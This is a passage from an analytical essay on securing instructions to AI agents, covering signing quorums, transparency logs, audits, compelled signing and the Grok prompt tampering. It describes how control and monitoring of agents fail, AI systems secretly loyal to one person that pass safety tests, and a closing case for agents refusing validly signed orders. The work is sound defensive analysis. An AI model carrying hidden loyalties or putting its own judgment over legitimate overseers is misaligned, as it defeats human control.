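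IANA sets a higher quorum for the rarer act of restoring the backup. If a disaster destroyed the modules, five of another seven outsiders would have to bring their shares of the key that decrypts the backup. Each of the seven must prove once a year that their share still exists.

### When the quorum cannot meet

In February 2020 a safe at one site failed to open the day before a ceremony. Workers needed about 20 hours over two days to drill through the lock (Davies, *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*), and the ceremony took place four days late. IANA (2020) had worried that the officers would have to fly home before the work was finished, with no date for another meeting.

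Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. According to Domain Incite, a trade news site, checks on DNS signatures would have started failing in July 2020 without another ceremony. IANA considered drilling open the officers' boxes. Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their holders present would destroy confidence in the arrangement. In the end, four officers handed over their credentials voluntarily, and ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explained that different staff members in the Los Angeles area would keep them. The ceremony was streamed online, and the officers watched remotely.

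The quorum of three still applied, but employees of one organisation could now meet it. ICANN also signed nine months of material instead of three, to avoid another ceremony that year. This left it with more valid signatures to guard.

Travel restrictions also delayed ICANN's replacement of the root key, planned for 2021. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, adds that ICANN abandoned a key it generated in 2023 because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their life. It generated another in 2024 and published it in January 2025, 21 months before first use, so that the servers that check DNS signatures would have time to add it to their trusted keys.

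The change took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was assessing them. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

These procedures suit a key used to sign four times a year. IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example, taking 1,000 actions a second between them, would take about 2.6 billion actions in 30 days.

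### What a quorum does to the odds

Suppose, as in the comparison of one authority with a hundred, that each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year. With five independent holders and a quorum of three, an attacker needs at least three of them:

P = 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The result is about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000.

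We can now add a 0.5% yearly chance that one cause, such as a flaw in the signing program all five share, compromises them all at once.

| Arrangement | Independent risks only | With a 0.5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2.49% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 0.50% |

With a quorum of three, the shared cause accounts for more than 98% of the remaining risk. Requiring a fourth signature barely changes the total risk, while halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it to about 0.26%. Once a company has a reasonable quorum, it should therefore focus on making the holders different from one another. They could use different devices and programs, and work for different managers. Having five copies of the same AI model check orders would be closer to having one holder than five.

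### Bybit

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was a failure of this kind. On 21 February 2025 attackers took about 400,000 ether, then worth about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after several authorised people had signed, each with a key on a separate hardware device. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page supplied by another company, Safe. Attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used that access to change the page's code. The altered code was designed to act only when Bybit's wallet was in use.

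That day the signers meant to make a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The web page displayed that transfer, with the expected address and amount, but sent a different transaction to their hardware devices. The devices displayed technical data that the signers could not readily interpret, and the signers approved the transaction. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, which let them empty the wallet. Within minutes the attackers had restored the web page to normal.

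Nobody stole a signing key, and every signature came from an authorized signer. Bybit used several separate signatures, but a threshold signature would have failed in the same way. A larger quorum would have failed too if the additional signers had looked at the same web page. Anyone could trace the money on Ethereum's public ledger, but only after the theft.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check each message before signing it. For digital currencies, they suggest this might include checking that the transaction is allowed and that the people concerned intend it. Bybit's signers did try to check, but they relied on information the attackers controlled.

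An independent display would have decoded the transaction inside the signing device, or on a separate computer running another company's software. It would have shown an order to replace the wallet's program instead of the transfer the signers expected. But one such display might not have been enough. If three of five holders must sign and only one has an independent display, three of the other four can still approve a false order. No more than two holders should rely on the same display, so that any three signers include someone using a different one.

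An automatic check could have helped even if all the signers were deceived. The wallet could have limited ordinary approvals to moving money to listed addresses, and required a change to its own program to wait a day. The delay would have helped only if someone had examined the pending change without using Safe's page.

If three managers read only the assistant's draft for invoice 17, which contains the account number from the forged email, they would be in the same position as Bybit's signers. Their signatures add protection only if at least one of them checks the account number against another source.

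### Different quorums for starting and stopping

A false order to start a payment can lose money permanently, while a false order to stop payments usually causes delay. If both orders needed three holders to sign, an attacker would find it hard to start a payment, but the company would also need three people to stop one.

With *n* holders and a quorum of *q*, an attacker needs *q* of them to forge an order and *n* − *q* + 1 to block one. With a quorum of three out of five, both numbers are three. If any one of five holders can stop the agents, an attacker who wants to prevent a stop must silence all five. However, compromising one holder is then enough to cause a false stop. If each holder has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the yearly chance of a false stop is about 9.6%. Requiring two holders lowers it to about 0.4%, but the first holder then has to find a second while the agents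 keep working.

The finance manager's company could use these rules:

| Order | Quorum | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task: "pay invoice 17" | One manager, within the standing policy | None | A thief with the manager's key can send up to $20,000 a day to approved suppliers |
| Change of standing policy: raise the payment limit to $5,000 | Three of five | 24 hours | A legitimate $5,000 bill waits at least a day, and longer if three holders are unavailable |
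| Emergency stop: halt all payments | One of five, with a second to confirm within an hour | None | One stolen key or one mistake can halt payments for an hour |

Like the temporary suspension of a key described earlier, the stop lapses if nobody confirms it. The verifier should then reject any further unconfirmed stop from the same key until someone has investigated. Otherwise, a thief could renew the stop every hour. Having five holders also means that one being asleep matters less, because any of the other four can confirm.

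Restarting the agents after a confirmed stop is dangerous, so it should require signatures from three holders. If one holder could restart them, a thief with a single key could cancel every stop. The quorum for changing the list of holders must be at least as high as the quorum for changing a policy, or an attacker would first add false holders and then use their signatures to change the policy.

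The number of key holders needed to sign a stop should depend on what the stop does. One holder may be enough to stop an agent that makes payments. A false stop to an agent that orders a hospital's medicines could hurt patients, so the hospital might require two holders and have staff ready to order by hand. If an agent cools a food warehouse, a stop should make it hold the last safe temperature rather than switch off the cooling.

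### The price in speed and deadlock

Computers can complete FROST's two rounds quickly, but people take longer to read an instruction. The company's 200 agents receive 10,000 instructions a day. If three people each spent one minute on every instruction, they would need a total of 500 hours a day, the work of about 63 full-time employees. The company could let programs hold the shares and sign automatically, but unless each program checks the instruction against different information, an intruder who deceives one will deceive them all. For routine tasks, it is cheaper to accept one signature and rely on the payment limits.

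Waiting for a quorum to approve a stop can negate the benefit of a fast halt system. OpenAI's halt system takes at most 35 seconds after a decision, but if the decision needed a second person who took ten minutes to answer, 10,000 agents could take 600,000 more actions during the wait.

A high quorum also makes deadlock more likely. Suppose each of five holders is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others. A quorum of three is then unavailable about 0.1% of the time, a quorum of four 2.3% and a quorum of all five 23%. As with theft, shared causes can make the real figures much higher. Five holders in one city all sleep at the same time, and the pandemic stopped IANA's officers from travelling even though they lived in different parts of the world.

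A hostile or stubborn holder can cause a deadlock too. In FROST, a single holder who refuses to answer or sends a wrong share makes the signing attempt fail. The coordinator can identify a wrong share and try again with other holders, if enough remain. Another protocol, ROAST, automates this.

The company can prepare for some deadlocks by signing in advance, as ICANN did in 2020. Three holders could sign an emergency stop and seal copies in two offices, so that staff could use it even if they could not reach any holder. A thief who found a copy could halt the agents but could not make them pay anyone. Storing a signed order to raise the payment limit would be far more dangerous.

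## How outsiders can watch the signer

Attackers can deceive a quorum of key holders, as they did at Bybit, and the resulting order still carries valid signatures. People outside the organisation may notice the order, but only if nobody can use the key in secret. A transparency log is meant to prevent secret use by keeping a public, append-only record of what a signer has signed or a CA has issued, built so that anyone can detect a later alteration.

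The best-known logs record website certificates. The DigiNotar breach prompted the creation of these logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Many browsers now reject a website's certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it.

### How the log is built

*RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revises an earlier standard, RFC 6962. It describes a method for website certificates, but the method would work for any kind of data. Suppose a log contains eight signed orders, numbered 0 to 7, and "pay invoice 17" is number 5. The log's operator hashes each order, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, the root, is left.

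```
                     root
              /               \
         h0123                 h4567
        /     \               /     \
     h01       h23         h45       h67
     / \       / \         / \       / \
   h0   h1   h2   h3     h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Changing any order changes the root. Anyone who has the root can also check that the log includes order 5 without downloading the other seven orders. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123, and the checker computes h5 from the order itself and works upwards:

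h45 = H(h4 ‖ h5)

h4567 = H(h45 ‖ h67)

root = H(h0123 ‖ h4567)

If the result matches the root, the log includes the order. (The real calculation puts a different marker before a single entry than before a pair, so nobody can pass off two joined hashes as an order.)

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. At 10,000 instructions a day, the log would reach 1,048,576 entries in about 105 days, and a proof would then need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

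The operator must also be able to prove that the log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(h0123 ‖ h45), when the log had six orders. The log now has eight, and the operator sends h0123, h45 and h67. The auditor recomputes the saved root from the first two hashes and the current root from all three. If somebody had altered order 2 in the meantime, no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a log of about a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

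When a CA submits a website certificate, the log immediately returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, so the CA doesn't have to wait for a new tree. If the log's operator later can't prove that the certificate is in the log, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

### Making everyone see the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the payment agent one that includes "pay invoice 71" and the finance manager one that doesn't. Each log would have its own root and pass both kinds of proof. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say users therefore have to trust each log's operator.

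Independent witnesses can reduce the need for that trust. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a signer send each statement to a group of witnesses before publishing it. For a log, the statement is the newest root. Each witness checks that the new root extends the last one it signed, then adds its own signature. The agent accepts the root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

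How many witness signatures are enough depends on their purpose. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the agent requires seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses would refuse, so the operator would need four dishonest ones. If the agent required only five signatures, the operator could show one root to five honest witnesses and the other root to the remaining five. Nobody would notice the conflict until someone compared the witnesses' records.

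Syta and colleagues tested their system with 8,000 simulated witnesses, separated by network delays of 200 milliseconds, and collected all the signatures in about two seconds. The system combines them into one signature, usually under 100 bytes, along with a record of any witnesses who did not respond. An agent can check the combined signature without contacting anyone, which helps when an attacker controls the agent's network connection and could block access to an honest log.

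Witnesses who can check that a log is consistent often can't tell whether its entries are true. For example, Syta and colleagues point out that only the CA may know whether a certificate names the right person. Witnesses would probably also have signed the transaction that enabled the Bybit theft, unless they had a rule against replacing the wallet's program, and their signatures would have shown only that others had a chance to see it.

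### Symantec and 1.1.1.1

In September 2015, Google found that the website certificate logs included a google.com certificate it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had issued it and said its staff had been testing. Symantec first counted 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then reported another 164 for 76 existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

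In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found further suspect Symantec certificates in the logs. An inquiry then showed that Symantec had let outside companies approve certificates without proper supervision. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt, while Symantec said only 127 were wrongly issued. Browser makers sided with Google and stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Chrome completed the process in October 2018.

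The logs showed outsiders a few certificates that Symantec could not justify. This gave them grounds to ask for information the logs did not contain, including how Symantec supervised its partners. Browser makers have since used the same sanction against Entrust, another large CA. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Entrust website certificates issued after November 2024 because of concerns about its compliance with security standards.

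The second case went less well. Cloudflare runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of the matching keys and could intercept a device's traffic could have impersonated the service to that device if it trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not.

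Fina had published the certificates in the logs. The first was more than 18 months old when someone wrote about the problem on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported it to Cloudflare through its vulnerability programme, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare began investigating on 3 September, after a third report on a public mailing list. Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates, some within minutes of issuing them. It revoked the last three on 4 September, and the oldest of those had been valid for 103 days.

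Cloudflare operates transparency logs and sells a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, but its own monitoring failed. The system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare's many legitimate certificates would also have produced more alerts than its staff could review, so the company had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that it had destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence of misuse. It also called the detection lucky, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in most programs that look up addresses. Unlike browsers, most of those programs do not require proof of logging.

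A log can therefore shorten the time an attack stays hidden only if someone is responsible for reading it and knows what should be there. Google read the entries for its own name and acted within days, but Cloudflare missed the same opportunity for a year and a half.

### Why code signing has no comparable log

Zhao and colleagues call code signing "more closed and opaque" than the system for websites. Researchers can look up website certificates in the logs, but they usually have to collect signed software to study code-signing certificates. If a certificate has signed only one piece of malware, they can't see it until somebody finds that malware.

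The CA/Browser Forum has discussed a public log for code signing for years. Its *Draft Minutes Feb 28, 2024 F2F Meeting* (2024) record a debate about why code signing needs public transparency, with monitoring tools left for a second phase. Delaying the monitoring tools looks unwise after Cloudflare's experience, because a log can go unread without good monitoring.

In October 2025, outside investigators told the CA/Browser Forum that a log would help, according to its *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025). When one CA revokes a criminal's certificate, the others normally do not hear about it. With a log, investigators could connect certificates from different CAs, and companies could search their own computers for software from the same signer. The CAs had tried sharing such information privately, but competition law made this difficult, because companies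 that agree to refuse a customer can appear to be conspiring.

The investigators also said that theft of signing keys was relatively rare and that most large criminal campaigns used fake or impersonated companies. This strengthens the case for logging certificates, because each fraud of that kind creates a new entry in the log. Signing with a stolen key creates no new entry, so a certificate log in 2010 would have shown Realtek's genuine certificate and nothing about Stuxnet. Detecting the use of a stolen key would require logging every signature, and one certificate may be used to sign millions of programs.

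People to read a code-signing log are also harder to find. Google can search the website certificate logs for google.com, a name that only it owns, but company names are not unique and criminals can vary the spelling. The Norwegian chiropractic practice whose name appeared on a malware certificate had no reason to watch a code-signing log, and an invented company has no owner to raise the alarm, so security researchers would have to do most of the reading.

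The main objection to a public log is privacy, because it would permanently display the names, and perhaps the email addresses, of people who sign software. The problem would grow if the industry made certificates easier for individual developers to get, as Microsoft proposed in March 2026. In the *2026-03-12 Minutes* (2026), Microsoft also asked for better ways to trace repeat offenders across CAs, such as giving every company a standard identifier. Those minutes don't mention a public log among Microsoft's proposals, although the *2025-10-30 Minutes* (2025) had listed one among ideas for deterring attackers.

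Microsoft's proposals then stalled. According to the *2026-05-14 Minutes* (2026), work on post-quantum cryptography had delayed them. The Forum's page *Posts by tag Code Signing* lists only one code-signing ballot between April and September 2026, which required certificates to include a policy identifier.

Public logs of website certificates spread because browser makers could reject certificates that were not in them. On Windows, only Microsoft could do the same for code-signing certificates, and doing so would break software from any publisher whose certificate authority was not ready to log them.

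### Apple and Microsoft log their own software

A company that controls both the software and the verifier can require public logging without industry-wide agreement. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a hash of every software version these servers may run in an append-only log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it requires proof that the server is running a listed version. Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it. When Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its models on Google's Gemini, the two companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on devices and on Private Cloud Compute.

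An intruder who stole Apple's signing key therefore could not secretly run altered software on one server. The phones would reject the software unless the intruder also added its hash to the log, where others could see it. But if Apple itself published a flawed version, the phones would accept it, and the researchers would have to find the flaw.

Microsoft announced a preview of a similar service, Signing Transparency, in November 2025. It records signed software, starting with Microsoft's own, in a log that customers can check. A log of Microsoft's releases could expose a version that someone signed outside the normal process. It would not reveal the certificates that Fox Tempest obtained, because those were for other people's programs.

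### What an audit can show

CAs must already hire independent auditors, usually every year, to stay on the lists of trusted roots. One certificate that Fox Tempest showed its customers was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) names its issuer as "Microsoft ID Verified CS EOC CA 01", and an auditor's report from July 2026 covers that CA.

Auditors of code-signing CAs generally work to a standard called WebTrust. The CA's managers first state in writing that they have followed their published practices and kept effective controls over tasks such as protecting keys, checking applicants and revoking certificates. The auditor then examines records, tests some of the controls and gives an opinion on whether that statement is fair. This opinion offers reasonable assurance, not certainty, and auditors warn in WebTrust reports that controls may fail to prevent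 or detect fraud.

An audit of this kind can show that staff carried out the required identity checks, but not that every applicant was the person named in the documents. A successful impostor, as Fox Tempest very likely was, leaves much the same paperwork as an honest customer. The CA could therefore follow its rules, pass its audit and still issue certificates to criminals.

Sampling makes detection even less likely. Suppose a CA issues 100,000 certificates in a year, 1,000 of them to one criminal group, and the auditor examines 60 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the group's certificates is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The auditor would then have to notice something wrong in a file that the CA had already accepted.

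Audits also come late. A certificate that lasts 72 hours may have expired months before the auditor sees its file. A log could show the certificate on the first day, but someone would still have to inspect the CA itself to find out whether it kept its signing key in proper hardware or let one person approve an application alone.

### A log for privileged instructions

A log for AI instructions could treat standing policies and live orders differently. Standing policies change so rarely that people can read every change, while only a program can check live orders.

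| Entry | Who submits it | What the public sees | What the agent does if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message or standing policy | The signing service, before the change takes effect | The text, perhaps after a delay | Keeps the previous version |
| New key for a manager | The holders of the offline root key | The public key and what it may authorise | Rejects the key |
| Live order: "pay invoice 17" | The signing service, within a minute | Only a root that covers that minute's orders | Refuses to pay |
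| Emergency stop | Whoever ordered it, afterwards | The time and the key used | Stops anyway and reports the missing entry |

Witnesses would sign the roots the log's operator publishes, not each live order. If the operator published one root a minute, witnesses would sign 1,440 a day, and a payment would wait about a minute for its proof. Most bills can wait that long. An agent that has to act within seconds could accept the log's signed receipt and check for the full proof later, but it might then carry out a false order before anyone could see it.

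The agent has to refuse any payment instruction that isn't in the log, or a thief could avoid the log by not using it. If the log fails, payments stop, so the company needs more than one, just as browsers accept certificates from several logs. An emergency stop doesn't have to be logged, because otherwise an attacker could prevent a stop by disabling the log.

The finance manager is the best person to check orders signed with the manager's key, because nobody else knows which ones are genuine. A program on the manager's phone could compare the log with the orders the manager had approved and raise an alert only when they differ, which would avoid the flood of alerts that overwhelmed Cloudflare. The program has to run on a separate device from the one that signs, since malicious software on the manager's laptop could hide a false order. The company could test this by planting a harmless false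 order every month and timing the response.

The signed malware that Zhao and colleagues studied went unnoticed for 51 days on average. A theft that went unnoticed for that long could cost about $1 million, even with the offline policy's limit of $20,000 a day. If the phone raised an alert on the first day, the loss would be at most $20,000.

None of this works if the agent's operator removes the check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. But these are ready only if the company deploying the system cooperates and its users have no more than moderate capabilities. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the system itself. An operator can also change a model's behavior through further training, which leaves no instruction to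 log.

### Text or hashes

A company can publish the hash of an order without revealing the text, but a plain hash gives little secrecy for short orders. Anyone could hash "pay invoice 1", "pay invoice 2" and so on until one matched. The signing service should add a long random number to each order before hashing it and keep that number private. The count and timing of entries may still reveal when a company is unusually busy, which is one reason to publish only a root hash at regular intervals for live orders.

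Hashes are enough for a manager to detect misuse of their own key, because the manager's phone has the genuine orders and can recompute their hashes. They are of little use to a customer who wants to know whether an AI company has told its model to favour certain products, because the customer would see when the system message changed but not how it changed.

Publishing the text would answer that question, and xAI already publishes system prompts for its Grok models. Publication would weaken security somewhat, since a system message may describe the tricks the model is supposed to refuse, and attackers could search the wording for gaps. It could also reveal unreleased products or a customer's private arrangements. However, secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, because users often persuade models to repeat their system messages.

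Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise for most system messages. The company would publish the hash when the message takes effect, then publish the text and random number 90 days later so that anyone could confirm it was the same message. This deters a company that fears embarrassment, but a harmful instruction could stay in force for those 90 days before outsiders can read it. If an instruction is too sensitive to publish at all, someone independent has to read it in private.

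### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Two AI companies have recently given outsiders inside access, though for broader purposes than checking instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

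OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither kind of access provides an ongoing audit of instruction channels. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to see who changed a system message if ordinary employees can, but a well-run company would keep its signing systems closed to most employees. At OpenAI, what assessors can see depends on the scope agreed each time. An assessor studying a model's behaviour has no particular reason to ask who holds the keys that authorise its instructions.

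An inspection agreement that covered instruction channels would need to give the inspector the current list of authorised keys, every system message in force and the records of who approved each one. It should also let the inspector choose which agents to examine, because a company could otherwise present a well-behaved one. A right to redact might force an inspector who found a secret instruction to leave its wording out of the report, so the agreement should at least guarantee the inspector's right to say that the instruction exists.

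A log of hashes can also show the inspector whether the company has handed over everything. If the log has 40 entries for system messages and the company produces 39 texts, one is missing. For each text, the inspector can add the random number, recompute the hash and compare it with the entry, so the company can't substitute a milder version written later.

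## When the rightful signer gives a harmful instruction

Keeping a signing key safe does not stop its owner from misusing it. The finance manager might decide to steal from the company, or might sign a payment under threat or because a court requires it. An employee with legitimate access to the signing system might use it without permission. In each case, the agents receive an order with a valid signature.

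### The order to Apple

On 2 December 2015, a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the FBI seized the work iPhone of one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. The county that employed Farook owned the phone and agreed to a search, but the phone was locked with a numeric passcode. It imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth. Without these protections, a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in well under an hour.

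An iPhone installs only software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not remove the protections itself. On 16 February 2016, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to do it. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays that the software added. The judge suggested that Apple write and sign a software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI entered guesses remotely.

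The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) called the order "modest". Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten of its 100,000 employees two to four weeks, and the government offered to pay. Courts had already made telephone companies program their computers to trace calls. The department also argued that Apple could not claim to be a bystander, because it had chosen to keep exclusive control over what software iPhones would run.

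Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. Taken literally, this overstates the danger, because each signed file would work on only one phone. The phone's identifier would be part of the file, so changing it would invalidate Apple's signature, just as changing "17" to "18" invalidated the manager's. But Apple could produce a file for a second phone by changing the identifier and signing again. Having already written the software, it could hardly tell the next court that the job would take weeks. Only the law could limit how many of these files Apple had to sign, and ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software* quotes Apple's complaint that state and local officials already wanted to open hundreds of other phones this way.

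The digital rights group EFF supported Apple on behalf of 46 technologists, including Ronald Rivest. It argued that a signature expresses the signer's endorsement, so forcing Apple to sign software it considered dangerous would violate Apple's right to free speech. The Justice Department replied that requiring a company to add working code to a commercial product raised no free speech problem. Whether or not it is legal, a compelled signature is less informative than a voluntary one. Users who see Apple's name on an update would wonder whether Apple wanted them to install it, and some might put off updates that fix security holes.

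In a footnote, the department said Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI do the work. The FBI could then have signed software for any iPhone without asking Apple again. Fortune (2016) reported that some lawyers called this the "nuclear option", and that a person close to the government said the government would not pursue the idea.

No court decided who was right. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later the FBI had unlocked it, and the judge cancelled the order on 29 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) reports that the phone contained only information about work and nothing about the plot.

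The Justice Department had told the court that "Apple alone can remove those barriers", which turned out to be wrong. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, found that one of the FBI's vendors had been almost 90% of the way to a solution before the government went to court. The head of the FBI unit that worked with this vendor said nobody had asked the unit for help. The inspector general concluded that FBI officials had not misled Congress or the court, because the FBI had no working method when they made their statements. Still, a court could have forced Apple to sign based on a claim that better communication inside the FBI would have disproved.

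A body that signs instructions for AI agents could receive similar orders. A court might require it to tell a suspect's agent to forward all incoming email to the police. The agent would already be running with access to the inbox, so nobody would need to write new software, and complying would take the signing body almost no work. It could not argue, as Apple did, that the order would burden it with weeks of engineering.

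### The change to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this went on for several hours.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system message, which the company calls its system prompt. According to the company's statement, quoted by Neowin, somebody made the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and circumvented the review that xAI required. The new text told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. When Grok later cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, the company attributed that to the same change.

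xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got access. One of its remedies was to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests an insider. Grok had no way to distinguish the altered prompt from an approved one, since both arrived by the same route. Signing would have helped only if the signing service refused any text without a reviewer's approval, and if the person who got around the review could not also get around the service.

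The company announced three remedies, which VentureBeat reproduces: it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to its review process and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. This was the second such incident. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

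"Unauthorised" was xAI's own description, and outsiders had no approval records to check it against. Events two months later show why that matters. In early July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI removed the line, apologised and blamed an update that for 16 hours had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

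xAI did not call the July update unauthorised. Publishing the prompts let outsiders find the new line in the prompt quickly, but extra checks against unapproved changes could not stop a change that the company had made itself.

### A few people commanding many systems

Grok's false answers embarrassed xAI, but a similar misuse of AI systems that guard buildings or operate weapons could be far worse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. Leaders who replaced those people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent.

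Even the Apple order depended on people being willing to carry it out. In March 2016 the New York Times reported that some of the company's engineers said they might refuse to write the software, or resign. If an AI system had written and signed it, Apple's management could have complied without those engineers.

Davidson and colleagues describe two further routes. In the first, the head of an AI project could build systems that pass their safety tests but are secretly loyal to one person. In the second, a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons development. Signed instructions would do little against secret loyalty, because a model trained to serve someone secretly might not need any order to do so. Signing could even make open misuse by a leader worse, because it would ensure that the systems obeyed only that leader.

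The paper recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups, enforce them on their own staff, audit models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable systems. It says governments should set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers could prevent a single secret loyalty from spreading to all of a country's military systems, but it would not help if one general could sign orders for every supplier's products.

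This forecast is about systems more capable than people, and nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. How much weight it deserves depends partly on whether governments will let AI fill the posts where a person's refusal to obey now matters. If they do, somebody has to decide in advance which orders those systems will reject.

### Bounded authority

Under bounded authority, some orders are invalid whoever signs them. A verifier accepts an order only if

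valid signature AND signer may give this kind of order AND order is not in F

where F is a list of forbidden orders. The second condition depends on who signed, but the third does not, and nobody can change F by sending a signed order.

This is stricter than the payment policy described earlier. Under that policy, three key holders together can raise the manager's $1,000 limit, because a company sometimes has to pay larger bills. But if F includes "erase the record of payments", no number of key holders can order it. Someone could still replace the verifier's software, but that should take more time and involve more people than signing a message.

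Apple could have applied the same idea to its phones. If an iPhone had refused any change to its passcode protections until the user entered the passcode, Apple's signature alone would not have been enough, and Apple could not have carried out the order of February 2016. But Apple also couldn't have repaired a fault in those protections on a phone whose owner had forgotten the passcode. The bound would also have blocked orders that a court considers lawful as firmly as orders from a thief, and prosecutors, who already complained that Apple had designed its phones to be "warrant-proof", would have objected.

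The root rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are bounds of this kind, because even OpenAI's own system messages cannot override them. Most are prohibitions, such as those against helping to cause catastrophes or physical harm. An employee who secretly edited a system message, as someone apparently did at xAI, would have no authority to cancel these rules.

OpenAI writes the root rules and trains the models to follow them. It says that anyone on its staff can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final version. This process makes misuse by one employee harder, but the company as a whole can still amend the rules or train a model to depart from them. Outsiders can notice an amendment because the rules are published, but they can't inspect a model's training in the same way.

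A limit that a model has learned is also less reliable than one that a program enforces, because models do not follow their training perfectly. But a program can only recognise orders that somebody has defined precisely. It can block an order to erase payment records, but not an order to help with a coup, which a plotter could divide into hundreds of ordinary-looking tasks.

### Whether an agent should refuse a signed order

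The case for letting the model refuse starts from the fact that an order sometimes has a valid signature even though nobody with the authority to give it wanted it, as the thefts, frauds and tampering in the earlier sections show.

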